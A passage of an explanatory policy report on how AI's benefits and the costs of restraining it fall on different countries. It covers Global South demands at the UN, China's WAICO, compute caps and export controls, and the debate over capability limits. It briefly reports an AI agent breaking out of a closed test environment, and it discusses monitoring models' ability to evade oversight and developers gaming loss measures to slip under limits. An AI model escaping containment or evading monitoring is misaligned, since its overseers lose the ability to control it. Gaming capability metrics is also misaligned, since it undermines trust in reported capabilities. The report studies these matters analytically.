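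A poor region could therefore gain from AI and still fall behind. Goldman Sachs projected in 2023 that AI would raise world output by 7% over a decade, a forecast the panel treated as intermediate. If that figure and the IMF's 4% for sub-Saharan Africa were both right, the region would be better off, but its share of world output would be about 3% smaller than without AI. The two forecasts rest on different assumptions, so this is only an illustration. But it shows why a government might welcome AI and still object to how the gains are divided among countries.

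### Do cheap services and open models close the gap?

An optimist can reply that most countries can benefit from AI without building it, just as they benefit from airliners built elsewhere. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. A subscription costs almost nothing compared with a $7 billion data centre, and a student in Dhaka can use the same model as a student in Boston.

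Countries can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt them. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the top American models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. By December 2026, however, the best open models were again some months behind the most advanced models. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records abroad, and the developer cannot revoke its access.

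The main reply is that a foreign supplier can withdraw most other kinds of access. The UN panel wrote of the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support" and expected national security concerns to keep the most powerful models restricted. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at finding software flaws for general release and limited it to a select group of organisations. It did so for safety reasons, but the hospitals and banks outside that group had the same flaws to repair. Politics also affects the supply of chips. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the United States had relaxed its chip curbs for the United Arab Emirates after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran.

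How exposed a country is depends on how it obtains its AI.

| Arrangement | What foreigners could still cut off | What the country has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription to a foreign model | The model itself, at any time | Internet connections and users |
| Open-weight model on rented foreign chips | The computing power and any future versions | Staff who can adapt the model |
| Open-weight model on chips at home | Future versions and replacement chips | The staff, a data centre and reliable electricity |
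| Home-built model on chips at home | Replacement chips | All of the above, plus training data, researchers and far more money |

Even the last arrangement leaves a country dependent on others. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those chips, and the US company Nvidia designs most of the ones used for AI. The panel put each company's market share at 80% or more. No country makes frontier AI entirely by itself, so a government that invests more can only gain time before a cut-off does harm.

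Suppliers would lose customers if they used this power, and a country that can switch to another supplier has less to fear. But a threat can work without being carried out, and a health ministry that has built its services around one foreign model will be reluctant to offend the government that licenses that model. Cheap services and open models have narrowed the gap between countries in the use of AI much more than the gap in control over it.

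Open models also create a conflict between the interests of dependent countries and a common approach to safety. Nobody can recall an open model once it is published. This appeals to governments that fear being cut off, but it also means the developer cannot stop someone who removes the safeguards. As open models become more capable, a rule against publishing the most dangerous ones would take away the kind of access that poorer countries can most rely on.

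### Resources, a voice and a free hand

Developing countries presented their demands at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 and at the General Assembly's high-level week in New York that September. The most systematic list is in the *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. The Centre called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. Its seven requests concern resources, a voice in making the rules, and freedom for countries to build and govern AI in their own way.

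On resources, the South Centre wanted more finance for AI infrastructure, including through a Global Fund on AI that the UN Secretary-General has proposed, more partnerships to train people, and compulsory sharing of knowledge and technology. The last request is ambitious because private firms, which produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, would have to give away what they sell. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked in New York for technology transfer, skills and affordable access (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).

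Some governments argued that they should receive resources in return for something they already supply. The South Centre proposed treating the data that companies use to train AI as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries would control how others mine it and would share in the benefits. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to process more of its own minerals and develop more technology. Minerals or data could give a country some bargaining power if buyers had few other suppliers, though whether they give it a moral claim on AI's profits is a separate question.

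Developing countries ask for a voice in writing the rules for AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued in New York that AI will affect every state, so every state should have had the chance to shape its rules. At a Security Council session the same week, the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to developing countries simply receiving norms that they had not adequately helped to write.

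The South Centre was more specific and asked for a real part in setting standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. This matters because whoever designs a safety test decides which failures count. The UN panel noted that current models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. An evaluation only in English could therefore pass a model that is dangerous in Amharic.

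The third demand is for each country to be free to develop and regulate AI as it chooses. India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and deploy them according to its own priorities. The South Centre wanted regulation to aim at "interoperability, not uniformity", so that national systems could work together under different rules. It favoured open-source AI partly because open-source systems help countries avoid depending on a single company's products.

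Rich countries would find some of these demands much easier to meet than others. Negotiators can divide money, training places and computing time in any proportion, which makes them suitable as side payments. Giving developing countries a say in decisions would take some control away from the leading states, and how much depends on whether the new participants can vote or only speak. The demand for freedom to develop AI is the hardest to reconcile with limits on development, because a cap on frontier training denies latecomers the right to do what the leaders have already done.

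These demands can also conflict. A government that accepts foreign chips may also have to accept foreign inspectors, and one that gains a place in international negotiations may be bound by what the other participants decide. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI. A convention strong enough to control American companies could also restrict the national models that Jaishankar wants India to build.

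### A divided Global South

Developing countries also disagree about how to weigh the dangers. Two days before Pakistan addressed the Security Council, Finland and Norway had launched an appeal for control of frontier models, with independent evaluation and testing before deployment. Twenty-two leaders backed it at launch. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said his country took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but added, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He feared a slowdown would let a few countries or companies control who could have the technology.

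This dispute is almost purely distributional. Dar did not question the danger, so stronger evidence of it would not answer his objection. A slowdown that came with guaranteed access to AI might satisfy him.

Nigeria's position is harder to classify. Vice President Kashim Shettima, reading President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." The word "paranoia" suggests that his government considers the fears exaggerated, which would make this partly a dispute over facts. But Shettima also acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, and contrasted this with its potential benefits for healthcare, education, farming and the economy. A government can accept a grim forecast and still think going without the technology would be worse, which could be a reasonable judgement for a country where many people lack a doctor.

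Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected on other grounds. He believes government control over innovation lets some people limit what everyone else can create. He promised not to regulate AI in advance and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents. This dispute is mostly over values, so more access to chips or a seat on a UN committee would not change his mind about regulation.

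| Country | Main request or position in September 2026 | Attitude to limits on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Slowing down must not restrict access | Open to a slower pace, on conditions |
| Barbados | Every state should help shape the rules | Wants common rules |
| India | Each nation's right to its own models | Puts national choice first |
| Nigeria | AI for health, schools, farming and growth | Suspicious of policy led by fear |
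| Argentina | Light regulation, limited liability, tax incentives | Opposed to regulating in advance |

These speeches are weak evidence of what governments would accept in a negotiation. Ministers can make them without giving anything up, and write them partly for audiences at home. None of the speakers named a sum of money or an amount of compute that would persuade their country to sign a limit. Still, the statements that Jahangir and Hendrix collected show that governments were making claims about shares and control while scientists were still debating the risks. They also make it doubtful that a single package of benefits could satisfy the whole Global South, since cheap computing time might persuade Pakistan but would probably do little for Argentina.

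### When more access does harm

Most of these governments see more AI as good for their people, but critics can point to harm it has done. The UN panel cited an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. Safeguards built around American or European habits may miss local kinds of abuse, such as a mobile-money scam in an East African language.

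Access to a useful AI service can still do harm. In a 2025 trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the exercises than those without AI, but did worse than them on a later test. A version that gave hints and worked through problems step by step raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the later harm. A ministry that bought the cheapest chatbot for its schools could therefore count every pupil as having access to AI even if the chatbot made them worse at mathematics.

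A state can also gain access to AI without its citizens gaining it, so a deal that shared benefits only between governments could satisfy every government involved and still make some of the people they represent worse off. AI makes it easier to monitor whole populations, and a government could ask for compute in the name of development and use it to watch its opponents. Data centres also use electricity and water that people nearby need.

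These are poor arguments for keeping AI away from developing countries. The children in the deepfakes did not need access to AI to be harmed by it, and withholding better models from their governments would not protect them. The ability to test systems in local languages and refuse the bad ones would help. The South Centre similarly said that access without the capability to use AI does not amount to inclusion, and it listed testing, evaluation and verification among the capabilities that developing countries lack.

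### China's offer

China has responded to these demands with its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37.

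SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all of WAICO's members. Besides China, there are 15 countries in Asia (where SESEC counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Barbados, Argentina or the Democratic Republic of Congo. Neighbouring Congo-Brazzaville is a member. Of the developing countries whose statements in New York appear above, only Pakistan and South Africa had joined.

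A country can join without siding with China. Brazil and Kenya also signed a declaration on multilateralism and UN reform that September with the European Union, Canada, Australia and India. Belonging to several groups makes sense for a government worried about depending on one supplier.

WAICO's stated priorities match developing countries' requests quite closely. It promises training, joint research and wider access to AI services, along with a platform to connect countries that need technology with those that can supply it. It will encourage open-source AI, and its founding agreement upholds national sovereignty. Any state may apply to join, and a Council will make its decisions.

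The resources offered so far are modest. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, though MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East described the pledge as 5,000 research projects. If they are training places, that is 1,000 a year, or seven or eight for each of the 134 developing countries that negotiate together at the UN. The stated priorities don't specify an amount of money or compute.

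China would struggle to promise many chips even if it wanted to. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Open models are easier for China to share because other countries can copy them without reducing China's own supply, but those countries still need chips to run them.

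It is less clear how much of a voice the other members will get. In August 2026 SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. China proposed the organisation, hosts its headquarters and is the only member whose companies build models near the frontier, so it is likely to have a lot of influence whatever the voting rules. One of WAICO's functions is to harmonise technical standards, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). SESEC left open whether this would lead to genuine pluralism or to members adopting Chinese-led standards in practice. If members did adopt Chinese-led standards, they would replace one dependence with another and have less freedom than India and the South Centre asked for.

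WAICO also does little to restrain AI development. Its founding documents refer to safe and trustworthy AI, but its three work priorities are building capacity, matching supply with demand and supporting the UN, and none of them would limit what its most advanced member may train. Members benefit without giving anything up, which helps to explain why 37 countries could sign within about two weeks. WAICO also gives them an alternative to what the United States and its companies offer. A second supplier is useful even if it is no more dependable than the first, because competition gives each a reason to offer better terms.

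## Who would bear the costs of restraint?

Unlike membership of WAICO, a limit on AI development would burden the countries that accepted it. Which countries it burdened most would depend on its form as well as its strictness.

Restraint has four main costs. The country in front and its companies lose income and perhaps their lead. Countries further back lose a chance to catch up. People who would have used better AI wait longer for medicines, teaching and higher incomes. Somebody also has to pay for inspection and compliance, which can expose trade secrets.

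### How the form of a limit shifts the bill

A training cap limits how much compute a developer may use to train one model. A pause temporarily stops all work on more capable models. Under a licensing scheme, developers need a regulator's permission to train or release a model above some threshold. An export control restricts what a country's companies may supply to certain foreign buyers.

| Limit | Leader's income and lead | Follower's chance to catch up | Users' benefits | Inspection and compliance |
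|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap, same for all | The leader reaches the cap first and loses most | Followers can still climb to the cap | Better models arrive later everywhere | Large developers, data centres and governments pay |
| Pause | The leader loses new sales but keeps its lead | Followers lose most, because the gap stays open | New models stop, existing ones remain | Governments must look for hidden work |
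| Licensing | The leader waits for approval, but so do its rivals | Newcomers with few lawyers and testers struggle | Users wait as long as approval takes | Applicants and the regulator pay |
| Export control | Chip sellers lose customers, developers keep their lead | The targeted country loses by design | Users in the targeted country lose most | Exporters and foreign data centres pay |

A pause would preserve the leader's advantage, while a cap could shrink it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) put American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A pause that stopped everyone at once would keep China seven months behind for as long as it lasted. Under a cap set at the size of the largest American training runs, American companies would have to stop scaling up at once, while Chinese companies could continue until they reached the cap. The American lead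 might not vanish, since developers would still find better algorithms and data, and those with more chips could run more experiments.

The leader's lost income is easy to overstate. A training cap wouldn't shut down data centres, so companies could use them to run existing models for paying customers, and each model would earn money for longer before a better one replaced it. The worst losses would probably fall on those who had bet on growth, including shareholders, lenders and suppliers such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, would therefore bear some of the losses.

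Inspection may be cheap for the largest companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argued that compliance would be a small fraction of the cost of development, because a high compute threshold would apply to only a few very rich companies, once or twice a year. A lower threshold would hurt smaller developers. A hypothetical $10 million audit would cost about 0.14% of the price of xAI's $7 billion system, but 10% of a national AI programme's $100 million budget.

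The loss of secrecy is harder to estimate. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it planned to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei has since proposed making such evaluators a principle of AI legislation. An American company might accept evaluators from its own country but refuse inspectors from China, who could learn how its models work while checking whether they are safe. Even if both sides grant the same access, the side that is ahead has more to lose from mutual inspection.

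### Three ways to cut 100 units to 60

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, divided as in the UN panel's estimate, with 75 in the United States, 15 in China and 10 everywhere else. Even if all governments accepted a risk assessment's finding that the total must fall to 60, they would still need a rule for dividing those 60 units.

| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
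| No cap | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| Proportional cut | 45 | 9 | 6 |
| Cut borne only by the leader | 35 | 15 | 10 |
| Equal shares per person | 2.5 | 10.2 | 47.3 |

The last row assumes populations of about 345 million, 1.41 billion and 6.55 billion.

A proportional cut takes the same 40% from everyone, but it treats today's holdings as the proper starting point. An American would still have about 140 times as much compute as a person outside the United States and China. Making the leader bear the whole cut follows the idea that those with the most should give up the most. Equal shares rest on the idea that every person has the same claim to compute, and would take 97% of what the United States has.

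China and the rest of the world would not necessarily want the same rule. China does best when only the leader cuts, and would lose almost a third of its compute under equal shares. The other countries would gain a lot from equal shares on paper, but to realize that gain they would need either 37 more units of chips or permission to sell the quota they couldn't use. In a vote among the three, the leader-only cut would beat either alternative, because China and the rest prefer it to a proportional cut, and China and the United States prefer it to equal shares. But countries don't make treaties by majority vote, and the United States could refuse to give up 40 units while its main rival gave up none.

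The risk assessment used to justify the figure of 60 doesn't establish which of these rules is best, but a more detailed one might rule some of them out. If the danger came mainly from the largest single project, cutting the United States to 35 could be safer than cutting it to 45. If the danger came instead from the number of separate groups able to build a dangerous model, spreading 47 units across some 190 countries could be the riskiest option. These are questions of fact, and governments would know in advance which answers suited them.

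The problem is also hardest when countries must cut existing compute. World capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so without a cap, 100 units would become 330 in a year. A treaty that held the total to 150 would leave 50 new units to allocate. If all 50 went to China and other countries, the United States could keep its 75 and no country would have to dismantle anything. The United States would still give up a great deal of expected growth, but governments may find it easier to forgo new chips than to give up chips they already have.

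### Where the treaty proposals put the burden

Published proposals mostly regulate individual training runs rather than each country's total compute. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most set a threshold in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. The three researchers left global inequality out of their review because they judged that the proposals did not directly apply to it. But the thresholds greatly affect who bears the burden.

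The lowest proposed threshold for training compute, in a treaty drafted by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, was 10²¹ FLOP. The highest, from the campaign group PauseAI, was 10²⁵. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2, an early language model, and 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4. The lowest threshold would therefore cover a model trained with half of GPT-2's compute, which a university or small company could afford. The highest would have covered only a handful of companies when PauseAI proposed it. Both thresholds apply equally to every country, but the lowest would extend regulation to many countries that have never had a frontier developer.

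Thresholds also have to change because, as algorithms improve, developers need less compute to train an equally capable model, so a fixed threshold allows increasingly dangerous models. Lowering the threshold would prevent this, but latecomers would then face a stricter limit than the leaders had faced when they trained models of the same size. A treaty could correct this by also regulating the leaders' existing models, which would somewhat reduce the leaders' current income.

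Scholefield and colleagues recommended a treaty under which developers above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would set the threshold, and governments would have to pause development if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. In early 2025 their review listed such institutes, or similar bodies, in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China had no official one. So most developing countries would have had no part in setting a threshold that could later bind their own developers. The review mentions a proposal for regional institutes to help states that lack the expertise or money to do audits.

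Scholefield and colleagues discussed three inducements to join a treaty: joint AI research, a share of AI resources, and trading advantages over non-members. They considered the last two the most promising, but included neither in the list of provisions for their own treaty.

The trade inducement would also work partly as a penalty. In a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues, countries certified as meeting international standards would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Belfield similarly proposed that only countries with a certified system of regulation could import the most advanced chips. He paired this with an international agency that would promote research, access and benefit sharing, so members would get something in return. But whether permission to buy chips is a benefit depends on what a country could have bought without the agreement. A country that already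 imports them freely would have to meet a new condition to keep doing so.

Finke's paper assumes that the argument over risk is largely settled. In his scenario, NATO members and China agree to cap training compute. They fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and they have similar expectations of its economic benefits. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

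Even these like-minded governments would have much to disagree about. A government that expected to win an unrestricted race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the treaty to end, while one that benefited from the cap could demand conditions that nobody could meet. Finke foresaw that some companies and other interested parties might likewise push to end the limits early, while others might try to keep them after they had become unnecessary.

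Countries outside the agreement would get less protection. Finke would let a signatory withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. He based this period on a scenario in which an outside country had obtained enough chips to train a model at the cap and the signatories needed time to stay ahead of it. He also expected the signatories to press other countries to join. India or Brazil would therefore face pressure to accept a cap that others had negotiated. If either stayed out and began to catch up, the signatories could leave the treaty in time to keep their lead.

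Finke acknowledged that limits would mean giving up short-term economic benefits, but he did not propose compensating those who lost them. He was writing about how an agreement should end, so the omission does not show that he thought compensation unnecessary. But it leaves open who would pay for five years of restraint, even among governments that agree they need it.

### A limit on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting what AI can do rather than only how much compute developers use to train it. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.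 The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

OpenAI suggested perplexity as a shared measure. A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. Lower numbers mean better predictions. If a model gives every correct piece a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, the same as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. In general, perplexity is e^L, where L is the model's loss, the average of −ln(probability) over the correct pieces.

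Like a training cap, a shared limit on how much smarter than people AI can get would affect the most advanced developer first, and the others could still catch up. OpenAI argued that without shared rules, cautious developers get left behind. The company halted work on its strongest models for a time in September after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment, and said it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A shared limit would place some of that disadvantage on its competitors too. But the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so it is impossible to work out how much any developer would lose.

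Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published his company's loss figures. But Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems or behaving well.

This omission could determine which company has to stop. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broad measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It would restrict companies that relied on better text prediction, while those that relied on reinforcement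 learning could keep improving their models.

Kaplan had two other objections. A company could change its training to make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and it could respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thought more likely to produce unintended behaviour. According to 凤凰网, he wanted to track not only loss but also a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

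Which of these measures best predicts danger is a factual question, and the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is good evidence against using loss alone. Even if the companies agreed on a measure, they would still have to negotiate the limit. A company whose best model fell just under the limit would have room to improve, but a slightly lower limit would stop it at once.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supported a limit on perplexity but doubted that it would be enough. Their extreme example of cheating was a model that never produces the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite, although it could be extremely capable. They thought competent auditors would probably notice anything so crude, but the auditors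 would need access to the company's training methods and data.

The analysts also worried about discoveries that companies made during a slowdown but could not yet use. Other developers might steal them and catch up, or a company that broke the rules could use them to get ahead. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit progress in training algorithms too. This would protect the leader's advantage, but it could place a heavy burden on countries with few chips, for which more efficient algorithms are one of the cheapest ways to catch up.

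### Restraint imposed on others

A country can also limit other countries' AI without asking them to agree. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains a rule on advanced chips that the United States put into effect on 19 November 2026. Earlier controls restricted shipments of these chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. The new rule requires a licence to supply the chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

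"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the American government's scale of chip performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators cannot always avoid the limit by dividing customers among several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that work as a single network. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The compliance costs therefore fall partly on companies in third countries, which must find out who ultimately owns their customers.

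The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The American government says buyers might divert chips from these countries. The rule exempts sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports them. A Malaysian company could therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor could install in Malaysia without one. Washington may grant many of these licences, but the Malaysian company would still have to apply and wait.

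In the units of the earlier example, suppose controls reduced China's compute from 15 to 9 and the rest of the world's from 10 to 8. China would have the same amount as under a proportional cap, but the United States would keep 75 units instead of falling to 45. Its share of the world total would rise from 75% to about 82%. American chip makers would lose some customers, though they could sell the same chips elsewhere as long as demand exceeded supply.

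The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) justified the rule on national security grounds and said the rule would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. The bureau did not present it as a way to slow AI for everyone's safety, so the rule is weak evidence of how Washington would share the costs of an agreed limit.

However, such controls could improve safety. A leader seven months ahead can stop for about seven months before its rival catches up. If export controls stretched the lead to a year, the leader could spend that year on safety research without losing first place. This could reduce the danger to everyone, including people in the countries under the controls. But the chip rule does not require American developers to slow down, and they could just as easily use the extra time to get further ahead.

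Some of the disagreement over the rule is factual. Good shipping and ownership records could show whether chips sent to Malaysia or Brazil end up serving Chinese companies, and whether American owners are easier to monitor. Beijing could accept this evidence and still object, because a more effective rule would put China at a greater disadvantage.

### Would delay hurt poor countries most?

Slowing frontier AI development could be especially harmful to people who have the least. A family with no doctor nearby has more to gain from a good diagnostic model than one living beside a hospital, and a patient who dies while waiting cannot benefit later. This is the most serious moral objection to a general slowdown. Pakistan's foreign minister warned about gatekeeping by those who want to protect their own lead, but the objection applies even if the people proposing a slowdown have no such motive.

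The size of the loss is very uncertain. If AI raised sub-Saharan Africa's output by 4% over ten years, as the IMF has estimated, and the gain built up evenly, a year's delay would leave output about 0.4% lower than without the delay. If AI produced a century's worth of economic growth in a decade, which is one reading of the World Bank's claim, the same delay would leave output about 16% lower, a loss forty times as large.

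A limit on frontier training might delay these benefits for less time than the limit itself lasts. Finke expected that people could keep using systems at least as powerful as today's under a cap. India's eye-screening programme works with existing technology and could expand to more clinics without a more capable model. Poorer countries could use a slowdown to deploy current systems. The losses would grow over time, though, as the cheap open models that usually follow the frontier stopped improving and researchers waited for tools that might find new medicines.

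Supporters of restraint can reply that poor countries are also the least able to absorb harm from AI. A hospital with no cybersecurity staff will take longer to recover from a cyberattack, and an engineered disease will spread further where few people can get tested or treated. Workers who lose their jobs may have no unemployment insurance. This reply applies only to disasters that a rich country could survive more easily than a poor one, since wealth would offer little protection from a catastrophe that killed everyone.

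Suppose, for illustration, that a serious AI disaster would reduce a poor country's income by 40% for ten years and a rich country's by 10%. Under the IMF's estimate of AI's benefits, a year's delay is worthwhile for the poor country if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. Under the World Bank's estimate, the delay would have to lower that chance by more than 40 points. A rich country that expected AI to add 7% to its output over the decade would want a reduction of more than seven points. The poor country should therefore favor delay more than the rich one if the IMF is right, and oppose it much more if the World Bank is right.

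Most of this dispute is factual. Better research could narrow the estimates of what AI will add to incomes, how badly a disaster would hurt different countries and how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. It could also show which benefits need more capable models and which need only nurses, electricity and existing models. How to weigh a patient who dies this year against people who might die in a later disaster is a question of values.

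Who should bear the burden of a delay is a distributional question. Even if Nigeria's government accepted every estimate and concluded that waiting a year was in its people's interest, it could still ask why they should bear that burden when companies in other countries had created the danger.

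## On what grounds can a country claim part of AI's gains?

A government that asks why its people should wait for AI's benefits may also think they have a right to a share. Ministers who asked for a share at the UN in 2026 appealed to need, minerals, data and national independence, often without distinguishing between them. The ground affects how much a country can claim, from whom and for how long. For example, a country that escapes poverty loses a claim based on need but keeps one based on having supplied training data.

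### Five arguments that everyone should benefit

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argued that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from technologies that transform life as electricity did, and that advanced AI may be one of them. Both researchers work at Google DeepMind but wrote in their own names. In their view, people must actually receive something useful, not just have a theoretical chance to buy it. The paper opens by contrasting two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and the family kept them secret for more than three generations. In 1959 the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free.

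Gabriel and Kasirzadeh gave five arguments, beginning with human rights. People have a right to basic goods such as food, health care and schooling. If a technology is necessary for providing those goods, or is the best feasible way to provide them, people who lack them have a claim to it. The duty to meet that claim falls first on their own government. If that government fails, the duty passes to others who are able to help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledged that most ordinary uses of AI do not yet meet the test of necessity. The argument also gives no further claim to people whose basic needs are already met.

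The argument from beneficence has no such limit. If people can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, they ought to do it, and AI developers could do a great deal of good by sharing their technology. The argument is weakest in assuming that the sacrifice is small, since frontier systems cost billions of dollars. The two researchers replied that it is small relative to the possible benefit, but some philosophers think the absolute size of a sacrifice matters too. The reply is more convincing for sharing access to a finished model, which a developer can open to more users fairly cheaply, than for sharing the income that investors expect from it.

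A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. Nobody chooses where to be born, so proponents of the argument from luck say that this is unfair and that more fortunate people should help correct it. The argument applies even if nobody caused the inequality. Critics can accept that the world is unfair and still deny that this alone creates a duty. They can also ask why the remedy should be technology rather than money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answered that technology has an unusually large effect on growth, and that rich countries are not making the financial transfers that fairness would require.

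Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's fourth argument is based on what they call the global tree of knowledge. AI developers draw on centuries of mathematics, publicly funded research and text by people all over the world. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that those who use this shared knowledge should give something back, and that those who maintain it today should get a return. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who passively receive a public good don't have to pay for it, but AI companies actively use shared knowledge to make a product. It is harder to show that everyone contributes, including small children and people on remote islands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh replied that nobody can trace each contribution, so the most practical course is to share with everyone. This is a weaker basis for a universal claim, because better tracing could show that some people had contributed nothing. They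 noted that the claim would be firmer if humanity owned the earth's natural resources in common, but that premise is much more disputed.

The last argument is about the world economy. Many philosophers think the rules of a national economy must be fair to everyone living under them, partly because people have little choice about taking part. International trade and finance also have enforced rules that shape people's lives without their consent, and some of these rules favour rich countries. On this view, those who profit from the system should help correct its results. The duty falls most directly on wealthy states, which could change the rules. It applies to AI developers only indirectly, as beneficiaries with the means to help.

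None of the five is both universal and uncontroversial, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh relied on all five together. Their conclusion doesn't specify the size of anyone's share. Ordinary sales could satisfy it if prices were low enough, so a company might argue that its cheap subscriptions already do. The entitlement belongs to people, so a government that kept the proceeds would not satisfy it.

### What developers and their home states can claim

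The UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights supports the claims of both developers and everyone else. Article 27 gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of science, and also protects the "moral and material interests" of those who create it. Many people think developers deserve a larger return because they took risks and worked hard. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agreed, and rejected only a claim to keep all the benefits. Exclusive ownership obliges everyone else not to use an invention, and they thought it difficult to explain how one person's work could create that obligation, especially when others had contributed. A developer can answer that other people are no worse off than before the invention existed. That argument works well for a seat belt, but poorly for a technology that might put people out of work or endanger them.

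Developers also need an incentive to invest, which is a separate reason to let them keep much of the gain, whether or not they deserve it. Suppose a company must spend $10 billion for a one-in-five chance of earning $100 billion. Its expected income is $20 billion, so it would still expect a profit if it had to give away 40% of any earnings. At 60% it would expect a loss and would not invest, leaving nothing for anyone else to share. If the chance of success were only one in eight, having to give away more than 20% would deter it.

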